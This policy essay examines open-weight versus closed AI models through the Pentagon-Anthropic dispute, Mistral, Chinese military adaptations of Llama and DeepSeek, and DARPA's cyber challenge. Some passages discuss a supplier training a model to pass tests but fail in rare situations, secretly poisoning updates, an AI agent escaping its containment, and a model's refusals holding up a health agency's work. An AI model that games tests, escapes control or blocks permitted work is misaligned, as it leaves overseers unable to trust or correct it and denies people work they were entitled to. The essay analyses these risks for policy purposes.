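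How a buyer runs an open model is better evidence of its motive. A buyer that mainly wants to save money will rent the model from the cheapest host. One that fears being cut off will want a copy on machines it controls, and may pay more or accept a weaker model to get it. The customers in Vercel's figures used hosted models, so they still depended on a supplier. They did gain some protection, because another host can take over if one stops offering Kimi K3, whereas only Anthropic and its chosen partners can offer Fable 5.

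A buyer that fears losing access to a closed AI model might keep an open-weight model in reserve rather than switch completely. In an example with invented numbers, losing its model for three weeks would cost a bank €10 million, and running an open-weight model on its own computers would cost €2 million a year more than renting a closed one. Switching is worthwhile only if the bank expects such an interruption more than once every five years. Keeping a tested open-weight model in reserve might cost €200,000 a year and prevent €8 million of the loss, which is worthwhile if the yearly risk of an interruption is above 2.5%. The reserve model would barely appear in usage figures, even though the bank downloaded it solely because it feared the closed model would be withdrawn.

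Governments have been more willing to build on weights they can keep. The developers of Singapore's Sea-Lion and Japan's Rakuten AI 3.0 can keep using the Chinese weights they hold, whatever Beijing or Washington decides. Rakuten launched its model before the suspension, so the order cannot have prompted it. Free weights also saved these developers the cost of training a large model from scratch, and it is unclear from their choices which advantage mattered more.

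### Mistral's sovereign option

The French company Mistral has made independence from American suppliers a large part of its business. It has published the weights of many of its models since 2023, often under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. It has released others for research only and charged companies for commercial use. Some it has kept closed to the public but let paying customers install on their own machines. In January 2026 France's armed forces ministry announced an agreement giving its services access to Mistral's models and software on French-controlled infrastructure.

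Mistral's customers can buy different degrees of independence. A customer that rents access has a supplier under French law, which may reassure a ministry in Paris, but Mistral could still cut it off, either by choice or on the French government's orders. A customer with the weights on its own servers can keep running them even if Mistral goes bankrupt or is bought by an American company. Mistral could refuse to renew a paid licence, but the model would still work while the two sides fought a legal dispute. The customer would lose updates and support, which matter more as the model falls behind.

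Mistral, unlike Anthropic, gives up the power to switch off a customer's copy as part of what it sells. Anyone can use its Apache-licensed models or download stronger Chinese ones for free, so customers who pay Mistral must want something besides a low price or the most capable model. Their reasons may include fear that a model will be withdrawn, distrust of Chinese developers, European data protection law, and help with installing and adapting the model.

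## The Pentagon and Anthropic: a military buyer that feared the seller's control

The US Department of Defense also came to fear a supplier's power over its AI model, although the supplier was American and the model ran on government systems. Early in 2026 it demanded that Anthropic drop its last limits on how the military could use Claude. Anthropic refused, and the department declared the company a risk to national security. Two courts have since ruled on that decision and reached opposite results. (The Trump administration calls the department the Department of War, which is the name in the court papers.)

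### Two limits in a $200 million agreement

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a version for national security work, on the platforms of Anthropic's partner companies. That July it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million to bring AI into more of its work. Neither side disputes this history, which comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

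Anthropic's usage policy gave the Pentagon more freedom than ordinary customers had. The military could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a person making the decision. The Pentagon did not treat these two limits as a danger at the time. After vetting Anthropic for 18 months, it cleared the company to support top-secret projects while the limits were in force.

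The disagreement began in autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's new AI platform for its staff. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to remove every restriction so that the department and its contractors could use Claude "for all lawful uses". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put a similar clause in every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two limits.

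Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. Anthropic also argued that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. A promise to obey the law would therefore not have reassured the company. Hegseth answered that Anthropic wanted "veto power over the operational decisions" of the military, and that those decisions belonged to the president and the American people.

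The Pentagon has a good claim to choose unrestricted tools, and a company is normally free to turn down a sale. The two sides could have parted on those terms. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) accepts that the department may choose its own contractors.

### From an ultimatum to a ban

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without its limits on use. It is hard to see how a company could be a supply-chain risk and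 also essential to national security.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. On 3 March he formally designated the company under two laws.

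Anthropic told the court that if these measures took full effect, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and related customers. It expected to lose several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, many times the value of the Pentagon agreement. These are the company's own estimates, but more than a hundred business customers had already told it they were worried about the designation.

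A closed developer that limits military use can therefore risk much more than the contract in dispute. A developer that published its weights under a permissive licence would never have this argument, because the Pentagon could download the model and use it without asking, but the developer would also have no say over what the Pentagon did.

### Could Anthropic switch Claude off?

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, led the negotiations with Anthropic and wrote the four-page memo that justified the designation. He warned on 2 March that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. Two weeks later he told the California court that the company was "reasonably likely" to do so. Engadget's *Defense Department says Anthropic poses 'unacceptable risk' to national security* quotes a filing in which the Pentagon also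 argued that Anthropic might do this if it decided that the military was crossing its "red lines".

Anthropic does have this power over the ordinary version of Claude, which it runs as a service. It used that power in June, when it cut off every user of Fable 5 on the government's order. Claude Gov reaches the Pentagon differently. Thiyagu Ramasamy, the head of Anthropic's public-sector business, described the process to the court:

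1. Anthropic trains a model and hands it to the Pentagon or to one of its main contractors.
2. Cloud companies and the Pentagon test the model's security and its answers to realistic requests. Anthropic responds to their feedback but does not run or supervise the tests.
3. If the Pentagon approves the model, it runs on government systems as a fixed file. Anthropic cannot see the requests, change the model or shut it down.
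4. To update the model, Anthropic has to train a complete replacement, which goes through the same tests.

Claude Gov includes a safeguard that scores each request for risk, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the safeguard cannot block anything. In April the company told the appeals court in Washington that it had no "kill switch" for a deployed model, according to Axios' *Anthropic*.

Ramasamy works for Anthropic, so his evidence is not independent. But the government had its own technicians and its own copy of the model, and it offered no evidence to contradict his. Michael's memo did not explain how a back door would work. He had also warned that Claude might "drift" as Anthropic added new data, which cannot happen to a file that stays the same.

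The Pentagon then changed its argument. Michael's declaration of 24 March discussed only the risk from new versions of Claude. Government lawyers later told the California court that Anthropic's access to a deployed model was "not DoW's true concern", and that they feared the company would secretly "poison" a future one. By September the government had also dropped its claim in the Washington case that Anthropic could control a model after deployment, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The kill switch that Michael described in March almost certainly did not exist.

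### Four ways to control a customer's model

A supplier that cannot switch off a model remotely can still influence how a customer uses it. The table compares four kinds of control over the ordinary Claude, Claude Gov and an open-weight model that the Pentagon has downloaded.

| Supplier's control | Ordinary Claude, run by Anthropic | Claude Gov on government systems | Open-weight model on government systems |
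|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting access | Can stop it at any time | Cannot stop the running copy | Cannot stop the running copy |
| Changing an update | Can replace the model without asking | Can offer a new version, which the Pentagon tests first | Can publish a new version, which the Pentagon may ignore |
| Training the model to refuse | Before release, with extra filters afterwards | Before delivery | Before release, but the Pentagon can retrain the model |
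| Setting contract terms | Can watch for breaches and cut off the customer | Cannot see breaches | Depends on the licence, and cannot see breaches |

Cutting access is the most alarming of these for an army, but Claude Gov's design rules it out. Anthropic could still refuse to sell the Pentagon its next model. The military's existing system would then become outdated, but it would not stop working in the middle of a battle.

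An update gives a hostile supplier a better opportunity. The supplier could train the next version to behave well in tests but fail in some rare situation that the tests might miss. The Pentagon could keep using the old version until it trusted the new one, but it would fall behind in the meantime. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, observed that many defence suppliers could try to slip unwanted functions into an update, and found no reason to think Anthropic would.

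A model can also refuse a request because of its training, without anyone at the company intervening. In 2025, for example, Claude refused some requests from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. The agency was using the commercial version instead of Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with it to solve the problem. A refusal that delays a health agency's work could lead to deaths in combat. Testing the model with realistic military requests would find many such refusals in advance, though probably not all.

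Contract terms bind the Pentagon legally but have no effect on the software. If an officer had used Claude Gov for a forbidden purpose, it might have complied, and Anthropic would not have known. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for permission to make an exception to one of the limits. He objected to this most strongly, and with good reason, because no commander under attack should have to wait for a company to answer the phone. But if the Pentagon had skipped the call, it would have breached the contract without disabling Claude. Anthropic had also offered the exception as a way to loosen its rule.

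Anthropic therefore had the most power before a sale, when the Pentagon wanted a new agreement and Anthropic could refuse to sign without its two limits. Once it had delivered a model, it depended on the Pentagon to keep its word.

### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts because they were made under different laws. Congress gave the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, sole authority over cases under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA). The other law, known as Section 3252, covers the Pentagon's purchases for national security systems.

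| | Section 3252 | FASCSA |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Date of ruling | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Must the supplier mean harm? | Yes | No, by two votes to one |
| Did the Pentagon punish Anthropic for its speech? | Yes | No |
| Result | Court blocked the designation permanently | Court upheld the designation |

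Lin decided that Anthropic was not an adversary under Section 3252, a law Congress passed in 2010 to protect military systems against sabotage and malicious code. She held that the law covers covert acts, not a company's open refusal of a contract term. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining claim, that it could no longer trust Anthropic, rested largely on the company's public criticism.

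Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for speech the Constitution protects. Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance", and Michael's memo complained about its hostility in the press. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to agreeing on a new contract. A month later, officials were discussing how to use Mythos, Anthropic's new model for cybersecurity, across the government. Lin thought that officials who feared sabotage would not have behaved this way.

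The Pentagon had also skipped steps that the law requires. Its own rules call for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it himself while negotiating with Anthropic. Nobody recorded any discussion of milder measures. Lin had pointed to one in March, when she wrote that the department "could just stop using Claude", as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* reported. Her ruling leaves the Pentagon free to do that.

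The judges in Washington had been more sympathetic to the Pentagon from the start. In April they refused to suspend the FASCSA designation while they considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they weighed the financial harm to "a single private company" against having judges manage military purchases during a war. At the May hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", and Judge Gregory Katsas worried that it "might not work in ways the government wants it to work" (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

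Katsas wrote the majority's opinion in September. FASCSA covers the risk that any person may sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it. Anthropic argued that "manipulate", in such company, must also mean something malicious. The majority gave the word a neutral meaning, roughly to arrange or control with skill. On this reading the law asks "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", in the words of the opinion that CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) quotes. (CCIA is a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court.)

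The majority could therefore uphold the designation even without a kill switch. It was enough that Anthropic had trained Claude and could supply new versions, because the company's training might make the model refuse or fail during an operation. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority relied on the refusals at the CDC and on evidence that Anthropic had supposedly objected to a military operation as a breach of its terms.

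Both are weak evidence about how Claude Gov would behave in combat. The CDC was using a different version of Claude. On the operation, the record before Lin contained only a remark by an unnamed Anthropic executive to another software company. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use. The majority still thought Hegseth's concern was reasonable and gave him the benefit of the doubt on a question of national security.

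Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, reading FASCSA as a law against deliberate subversion through deception. She warned that under the majority's definition, a contractor becomes a supply-chain risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce contract restrictions that the Pentagon considers unreasonable. Lawyers at Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer ask whether the ruling would also cover a cloud company that threatens to cut off service because the government hasn't paid its bills.

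According to Mondaq's analysis for contractors, the D.C. Circuit distinguished Lin's reading of Section 3252 rather than rejecting it. Section 3252 concerns adversaries, so it can require hostile intent even if the law before the D.C. Circuit, which covers any person, does not. Each court could therefore be right about its own law, but they cannot both be right about why Hegseth acted. Lin found that he was punishing criticism, whereas the D.C. Circuit majority found "no causal connection" between Anthropic's speech and the designation, which it attributed to the failed negotiations.

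The majority described a real danger, but every large language model carries it. OpenAI, Google and the developers of open-weight models also train their models in ways their customers cannot fully check. The Pentagon may prefer suppliers that accept its terms, and the danger is a good reason to test models and keep a replacement ready. But it is a much weaker reason to make other companies remove Claude from their work for the Pentagon, because Anthropic's refusal to sign a clause did not make Claude any less predictable.

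On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The court had not announced a decision by mid-November, when the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse last updated its record. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can order contractors to stop using Claude in their work for it. Such an order does not automatically cover a contractor's unrelated business, so the company might still use Claude there. Steptoe found in October that the Pentagon had not yet posted the formal notice it needs to apply the exclusion broadly.

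### Moving off Claude

The Pentagon started replacing Claude without waiting for the courts. On 10 September, Michael said that it had moved about 90% of its classified work to other models and expected to finish by the end of the month, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). The switch included Maven, a system from the software company Palantir that military staff use in operations. Michael, who had an interest in presenting the change as a success, said that Maven's users liked OpenAI's newer models better than Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than both.

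He also admitted that, apart from the quarrel, the Pentagon had made a mistake by relying on a single model for this work, because it would have been stuck if that model had fallen behind. It now wants several at once, because the leading developer may change from month to month. In 2026 it made agreements with a number of suppliers, including Nvidia and the American start-up Reflection AI for open models.

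Having several suppliers already protects the Pentagon against a veto by any one of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of three companies has a 10% chance of refusing an important use in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance that all three refuse is 0.1%. In practice they might well refuse together, for instance after an accident that frightened the industry. A replacement also has to be running before it is needed. The Pentagon gave itself six months to move off Claude, which would be far too slow if a supplier refused in wartime.

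Changing the model did not solve all the Pentagon's problems with AI. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much as four hours on government systems. The official attributed the difference to features missing from GenAI.mil, where staff could not build agents or connect the AI to their email. An open-weight model would also lack these features unless someone installed them.

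### What open weights would add

Open weights appeal to a military buyer because the seller cannot withhold the model once the buyer has a copy. The Pentagon can retrain the model to stop refusing military requests. It can also hire any competent contractor to run it, so the developer cannot use a new contract to renegotiate the permitted uses. These advantages require a licence that does not limit military use, so the Pentagon would have to check the licence for each model.

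Open weights, however, would have given the Pentagon less additional control over what it had with Claude Gov than the dispute suggests. Anthropic already could not stop the model inside government systems. Open weights would mainly have freed the Pentagon from the two contractual limits and let it change the model's training. OpenAI, Google and xAI can offer freedom from those limits without publishing anything, by accepting all lawful uses.

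A developer could also give the Pentagon the weights privately, with a permanent right to run and alter them, much as Mistral lets paying customers install some of its closed models. The Pentagon would then have the copy it needs without the weights being published. Publishing them would let foreign militaries use the same model, so a general who wanted only independence from the supplier would have reason to prefer the private arrangement.

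Published models have some advantages for a military buyer. Anyone trying to sabotage the Pentagon through one would have to hide the harmful behaviour in a file that thousands of people were studying, although researchers cannot reliably find every hidden behaviour. A published model should also cost less than a private copy of a leading closed one, whose developer would have to trust the government to keep its most valuable asset secret.

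In return, the Pentagon would have to do more of the work itself. It already tested each version of Claude Gov, but Anthropic fixed the problems the Pentagon found. If an open-weight model gives dangerous advice or mishandles a type of request, the Pentagon needs its own staff or a contractor to correct the model, and then has to test it again. It would also have to supply its own monitoring and security controls. Retraining the model to remove unwanted refusals could also make it more willing to follow an enemy's instructions hidden in a captured document.

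Updates are the harder problem, because the Pentagon can keep an old open-weight model forever, but Michael wants the latest ones and no developer is obliged to publish a successor. Meta, for example, quickly moved its best models behind a paywall. The Pentagon may also lag further behind closed models than other users of open-weight models do, because the leading open-weight model is Chinese and members of Congress want to keep Chinese models out of federal work.

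Open weights therefore suit the Pentagon best as a reserve, and for tasks where a somewhat older model is good enough. It could use several closed models for most of its work and keep a tested open model running alongside them. If a supplier then withdrew, the Pentagon would lose some quality but could continue its operations.

### Who can stop a model in the field?

Hegseth wanted a model that no company could stop, but the Pentagon did not ask for one that the military itself could not stop. An officer in charge of the computers can shut down either Claude Gov or an open-weight model by ending the program.

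That becomes harder when the model controls something far away. A drone that has lost its radio link cannot receive an order to turn back, whoever trained its software. A group of AI agents might also act faster than their supervisors can follow, or escape the system meant to contain them, as an agent built on OpenAI's models did in July. Whether the weights are published or withheld, commanders keep control in such cases only if engineers have planned for it, for example by making a drone return when it loses contact.

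The dispute still affects human control, because one of Anthropic's limits concerned weapons that act without it. The limit was a written promise that could not have stopped a weapon in flight, but it let Anthropic object before the Pentagon built such a weapon around Claude. Under an "all lawful uses" clause, or with a freely licensed open model, only the government decides how much supervision a weapon needs.

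If the Pentagon runs open-weight models, it will also have to keep track of its copies. Units and contractors may each retrain a model for their own purposes. If one version proves dangerous, no supplier can withdraw it, and an order from headquarters to shut it down will work only if someone knows which machines are running it.

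## Military use and military publication: Llama in Chinese defence research and DARPA's cyber tools

The Pentagon feared that a supplier might withhold a model from it, but a developer that publishes its model's weights cannot withhold the model from anyone, including the armies of rival countries. The best-known case is ChatBIT, which Chinese researchers, some of them at military institutes, built from Meta's Llama. Defence bodies also publish software. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, paid for AI systems that find and repair software flaws, and it required the finalists to give them away.

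### What the Chinese researchers built

*Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes ChatBIT, a chatbot for military questions. The paper appeared in a journal published by China's National University of Defense Technology. Two of the six researchers worked at the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), and the others worked at universities in Beijing. The team wanted help with open-source intelligence, which is information anyone can obtain, such as news and published papers. Existing language models invented too many facts for this work.

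The researchers collected about 100,000 dialogue records online and used them to fine-tune LLaMA-13B, a Meta model with 13 billion weights. They compared the resulting model, ChatBIT, with Vicuna-13B, a chatbot that others had made from the same Meta model. ChatBIT scored between 1.6 and 3.2 points higher on four measures, which normally run from 0 to 100.

These measures, BLEU and three versions of ROUGE, count how many words or phrases an answer shares with a reference answer. Suppose the reference is "the radar can detect the aircraft" and a model answers "the radar cannot detect the aircraft". The answer is wrong, but it scores well on the simplest version of ROUGE because it contains five of the reference's six words. Zhang and colleagues conclude that ChatBIT is more accurate and reliable than Vicuna, but their scores mainly show that ChatBIT's wording is closer than Vicuna's to the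 reference answers.

Pomfret and Pang (2024) brought ChatBIT to wide attention on 1 November 2024 with their Reuters article *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*. They reported that ChatBIT outperformed some models that were roughly 90% as capable as GPT-4. Cheung (2024), in *PRC Adapts Meta’s Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, traces the 90% figure to a claim about Vicuna, so it isn't a measurement of ChatBIT.

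Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, told Reuters that 100,000 records were "a drop in the ocean" beside the trillions of tokens used to train most models. The objection is weak because the researchers were fine-tuning an existing model, which takes far less data than training a new one. The lack of any realistic test is a better reason to doubt that they achieved much.

Nobody outside China has established whether the PLA ever used ChatBIT. The paper does not report whether the model entered service, and Reuters could not confirm its capabilities. The researchers hoped to extend it to strategic planning, training simulations and command decisions.

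Reuters identified the model behind ChatBIT as Llama 2, which anyone could download. But the paper's abstract names LLaMA-13B, from the first Llama family, which Meta had meant only for approved researchers before it leaked. It is unclear how the Chinese researchers got their copy. ChatBIT is therefore a better example of the weakness of restricted releases than of what happens when a company decides to publish a model.

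Other Chinese defence researchers did use Llama 2. Cheung describes a team at the state aircraft maker AVIC that used it to choose settings for jamming enemy radar, while a second AI system made the moment-to-moment adjustments. In a simulation, this raised the jamming system's score by about 25 to 31%. Researchers at an institute of the arms maker Norinco studied how Llama 2 could control simulated troops in training exercises.

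### A ban that bound only the law-abiding

Meta's *LLaMA LICENSE AGREEMENT*, which covered the first Llama models, prohibited their use for military purposes or surveillance. Any breach ended the user's rights automatically, and Meta could also end them by giving notice. But the user would still have the model file and could keep running it. To enforce the licence further, Meta would have had to sue, and under the licence disputes went to the courts of San Mateo County, California. A Chinese military institute has little reason to appear there or to obey a judgment against it.

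Meta's director of public policy, Molly Montgomery, told Reuters that any use of its models by the PLA was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". Meta also said it took measures to prevent misuse, but it could do very little about a copy already in Beijing.

Three days after the Reuters article, Meta allowed American defence agencies and their contractors to use Llama. Deccan Herald called this an exception to the company's ban on military use. Clegg (2024) announced the change in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* with 14 partner companies already in place, so Meta had probably been preparing it before the article appeared. Oracle was using Llama to summarise aircraft maintenance documents. Scale AI was fine-tuning it for tasks including planning operations and identifying adversaries' vulnerabilities.

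Until then, the ban had probably held back the PLA less than American contractors such as Lockheed Martin, which had good reason to respect a licence. The exception removed the contractors' disadvantage but did not change the PLA's ability to use Llama.

Meta soon extended the permission to Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. In September 2025 it added France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, NATO and the institutions of the European Union. Kaplan (2025), in *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies*, explained why downloadable models suit defence users. A government can run Llama without sending sensitive data to an AI company, fine-tune it on secret material, and put it on devices in the field. These advantages are equally useful to armies that Meta has not approved.

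The licence for Llama 4, published in 2025, still prohibits military use by everyone without such an exception. Meta dropped this restriction for Muse Glimmer, released in August 2026 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which does not limit what people use the model for. The PLA is still subject to American export law, but Meta's licence no longer bars it from using the model. Meta lost little by dropping a clause it couldn't enforce, since the model is small and trails several Chinese ones.

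### From Llama to DeepSeek

Chinese military users have since turned to Chinese models, especially DeepSeek. The security company Recorded Future (2025) judged that the PLA very likely adopted DeepSeek's models rapidly in early 2025. That October, Reuters reported seeing a dozen PLA tenders from that year that indicated the use of DeepSeek, and only one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. The table compares these projects with the earlier ones.

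| Model | Organisation | Military task | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B | Academy of Military Science and two universities | Answering questions about military intelligence | Compared with one similar chatbot |
| Llama 2 | AVIC | Jamming radar | Tested in a simulation |
| Llama 2 | Norinco institute | Controlling simulated troops | Research paper |
| DeepSeek | Norinco | Driving a support vehicle at up to 50 km/h | Unveiled in February 2025 |
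| DeepSeek | Beihang University | Helping drone swarms to target small aircraft | Patent filing |
| DeepSeek | Xi'an Technological University | Assessing 10,000 battle scenarios in 48 seconds | Researchers' own claim |

None of this proves that a Chinese unit relies on DeepSeek in operations, because a patent may describe something nobody has built and a tender describes only what a buyer wants. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* found dozens of PLA procurement documents for DeepSeek-based tools over six months. They are a tiny share of the several million notices posted on the same website in that time, at around 25,000 a day. However, the PLA presumably does not advertise its most sensitive purchases.

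Even so, the requests cover serious military tasks. One was for a DeepSeek-based system to command a group of unmanned vehicles, according to *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The Decoder reports that three CSET researchers went through thousands of PLA requests from a three-year period and found trials of AI for cyber defence, tracking ships, acquiring targets and spreading disinformation with deepfakes.

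PLA researchers like DeepSeek because it is Chinese and, they say, runs well on Huawei's chips, which are less advanced than Nvidia's. But the Jamestown Foundation cites experts at an artillery academy who think R1 is too large for small drones and V3 sometimes gives dangerous tactical advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively. These experts call V3 the more compact of the two, but the full models are the same size, so they may have tested a reduced version. Others worry that an enemy could study the openly available code and weights to find ways of deceiving the model, a risk shared by everyone who uses published weights.

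### Does publishing a model arm foreign militaries?

Publishing a model strengthens a foreign army only if the army would otherwise have to use something worse, the model's quality matters to the army's task, and the developer could have prevented the army from getting the model.

By the time the ChatBIT paper appeared, its researchers had Chinese alternatives, including a Qwen model of about the same size that Alibaba had published in September 2023. The researchers may have chosen Llama because they started early or because it had better tools. The PLA's later preference for DeepSeek shows even more clearly that it does not need American weights.

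But American publication helped create some of those alternatives. DeepSeek's first language model largely followed Llama's design. If Meta had published nothing in 2023, Chinese developers might have taken longer to produce models good enough for the PLA to prefer them. This effect is impossible to measure, and it cannot be repeated now that Chinese developers lead in open-weight models.

The best Chinese open-weight model trails the best closed model by about three months, so the PLA would gain roughly three months on general tests if Anthropic published its leading model. It would gain little from Muse Spark Open, because a better Chinese model is already available. The argument against publication therefore applies mainly to American models that their developers already withhold.

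If Moonshot kept its models closed, the PLA could probably still get them, since a Chinese company would find it hard to refuse its own government. A US State Department spokesperson told Reuters that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations. Publication matters more to armies that could neither order Moonshot to cooperate nor train a comparable model themselves. These include the armies of American allies and of countries that both Washington and Beijing might prefer not to help.

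How much a better language model helps depends on the task. An analyst who summarises foreign news would notice the difference between a good model and a mediocre one. A drone needs a small, fast program, reliable sensors and a radio link that survives jamming, and a large model's skill at mathematics provides none of these. The researchers' main difficulty with ChatBIT was invented facts, and there is no good evidence that fine-tuning solved it. General ability matters most in hacking, because a model that is good at reading and writing code is already close to what the attacker needs.

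Hardware also limits military use of AI models. Reuters found 35 patent applications from the PLA's defence university and other Chinese universities with military ties that mentioned Nvidia's A100 chip, and 15 that mentioned Huawei's equivalent. CSET uses the PLA's procurement documents to argue for limiting China's access to advanced chips. If an army can download a good model for free, chips are one of the few things a foreign government can still withhold from it. Nvidia disputes that the PLA needs its products, telling Reuters that small quantities of old, second-hand chips enable nothing new and that China has enough chips of its own for all its military uses.

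### Would a closed model stay secret?

Zuckerberg responded to the military argument in his July 2024 letter, where he argued that closing American models would not keep them from China. He wrote that America's adversaries are good at espionage, that a model fits on a thumb drive, and that most technology companies are far from secure enough to prevent theft. He thought that if models were closed, a few large companies and hostile governments would have the leading ones, while start-ups and universities would not.

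He is right about the size: at two bytes per weight, Llama 3.1 405B takes up about 810 gigabytes, which fits on a large thumb drive. He also has some support from outside Meta. William Hannas of CSET told Reuters he didn't see how anyone could keep China "out of the cookie jar", although he was referring to the many scientists who work with Chinese colleagues rather than to theft.

Even so, a risk of theft is a weak reason to publish. If there is a 50% chance that Chinese spies will steal a closed model, publishing it raises the chance that China gets it to 100%. Publication would make little difference only if theft were almost certain. There is little public evidence that it is, though spies may have succeeded without anyone noticing or admitting it.

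A thief also gets less than someone who downloads a published model. The stolen copy will be out of date in a few months, so spies have to keep stealing new versions, and they cannot share them widely without revealing the theft. A smaller country or an armed group may have no spies capable of stealing a model, but could download a published one in an afternoon.

A company that keeps its weights private can also make theft less likely by limiting who has access to them and how fast data can leave its servers. At 10 megabits per second, copying those 810 gigabytes would take about a week, which gives security staff time to notice. A company that has decided to publish its weights has no reason to pay for these protections.

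Zuckerberg's argument is strongest when the choice is between publishing a model and protecting it badly, as Meta did with LLaMA-13B. A model that stays on its developer's machines is better protected, though state-linked hackers can still use it through ordinary accounts, as they did with Claude.

By August 2026 Zuckerberg was making a different argument, because China had strong open models of its own. In *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, Nolan (2026) quotes him as opposing restrictions on foreign open models and saying that American ones should be "the best globally". Clegg had made a similar case in 2024, when he predicted that the world would settle on one open standard for AI, as it had with Linux, and argued that it should be American. An American standard might bring the United States commercial and political influence, but it would not let the US government control how a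 foreign army uses its copy of a model.

### DARPA's competition to repair software

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge ran from August 2023 to August 2025. Each team built a system that had to find and repair flaws in software without human help. The organisers took open-source programs that are in wide use and planted flaws in them. For each task:

1. The system examined the program's source code, or a recent change to it.
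2. It searched for an input that made the program crash or misbehave, which proved that the flaw was real.
3. It wrote a repair.
4. The organisers checked that the repair removed the flaw and that the program still worked.

Seven teams won $2 million each in the semifinal. In the final, Team Atlanta, a group led by the Georgia Institute of Technology, won $4 million. Two security companies, Trail of Bits and Theori, won $3 million and $1.5 million respectively. DARPA had also given small companies $7 million to help them enter, which brought the total prize money to $29.5 million.

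By DARPA's count, the finalists together found 54 of the planted flaws, though no single team found them all, and they repaired 43. The semifinalists a year earlier had found 22 and repaired 15. The finalists also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and supplied repairs for 11 of them. Each task cost an average of $152 in computing and AI services, which is very cheap for a security expert's work but leaves out the cost of building the systems.

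DARPA required teams to publish their systems as a condition of taking part in the final. Four teams did so when DARPA announced the results on 8 August 2025, and the others were to follow. DARPA wanted the systems published because hospitals, water companies and power stations depend on open-source programs, many of them maintained by a few volunteers. The armed forces run much of the same software. DARPA could have kept the systems and repaired some of these programs itself, but it could not have found every program that needed repair or persuaded every maintainer to accept its changes. It offered another $1.4 million to teams that helped put their systems into use.

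The published systems are programs that send requests to general-purpose models, and during the competition they relied heavily on closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Anyone can keep the code forever, but a company could still cut off access to its model. A maintainer worried about this can connect an open-weight model instead, with somewhat worse results.

### Ghidra, and tools that also help attackers

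The US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks into foreign computer systems and helps defend American ones, had set a precedent in March 2019 by publishing Ghidra. This program reconstructs readable code from finished software when the user doesn't have the source code. Security analysts use it to work out what a computer virus does. The NSA said that publication would help defenders and train students, some of whom it might later hire.

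The NSA gave up very little by publishing Ghidra. WikiLeaks had revealed the program's existence two years earlier, and foreign governments could already buy a commercial product that did a similar job. Students and small companies that could not afford the commercial product gained the most. The NSA did not publish what it had learned by using Ghidra, such as which foreign systems have flaws and how to exploit them.

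The two releases suggest that defence bodies publish what protects systems they share with civilians, and withhold what gives them an advantage over an opponent. But many tools do both. An attacker can use Ghidra to look for flaws in a commercial product, and the first half of a DARPA system produces the input an attacker needs to crash a program.

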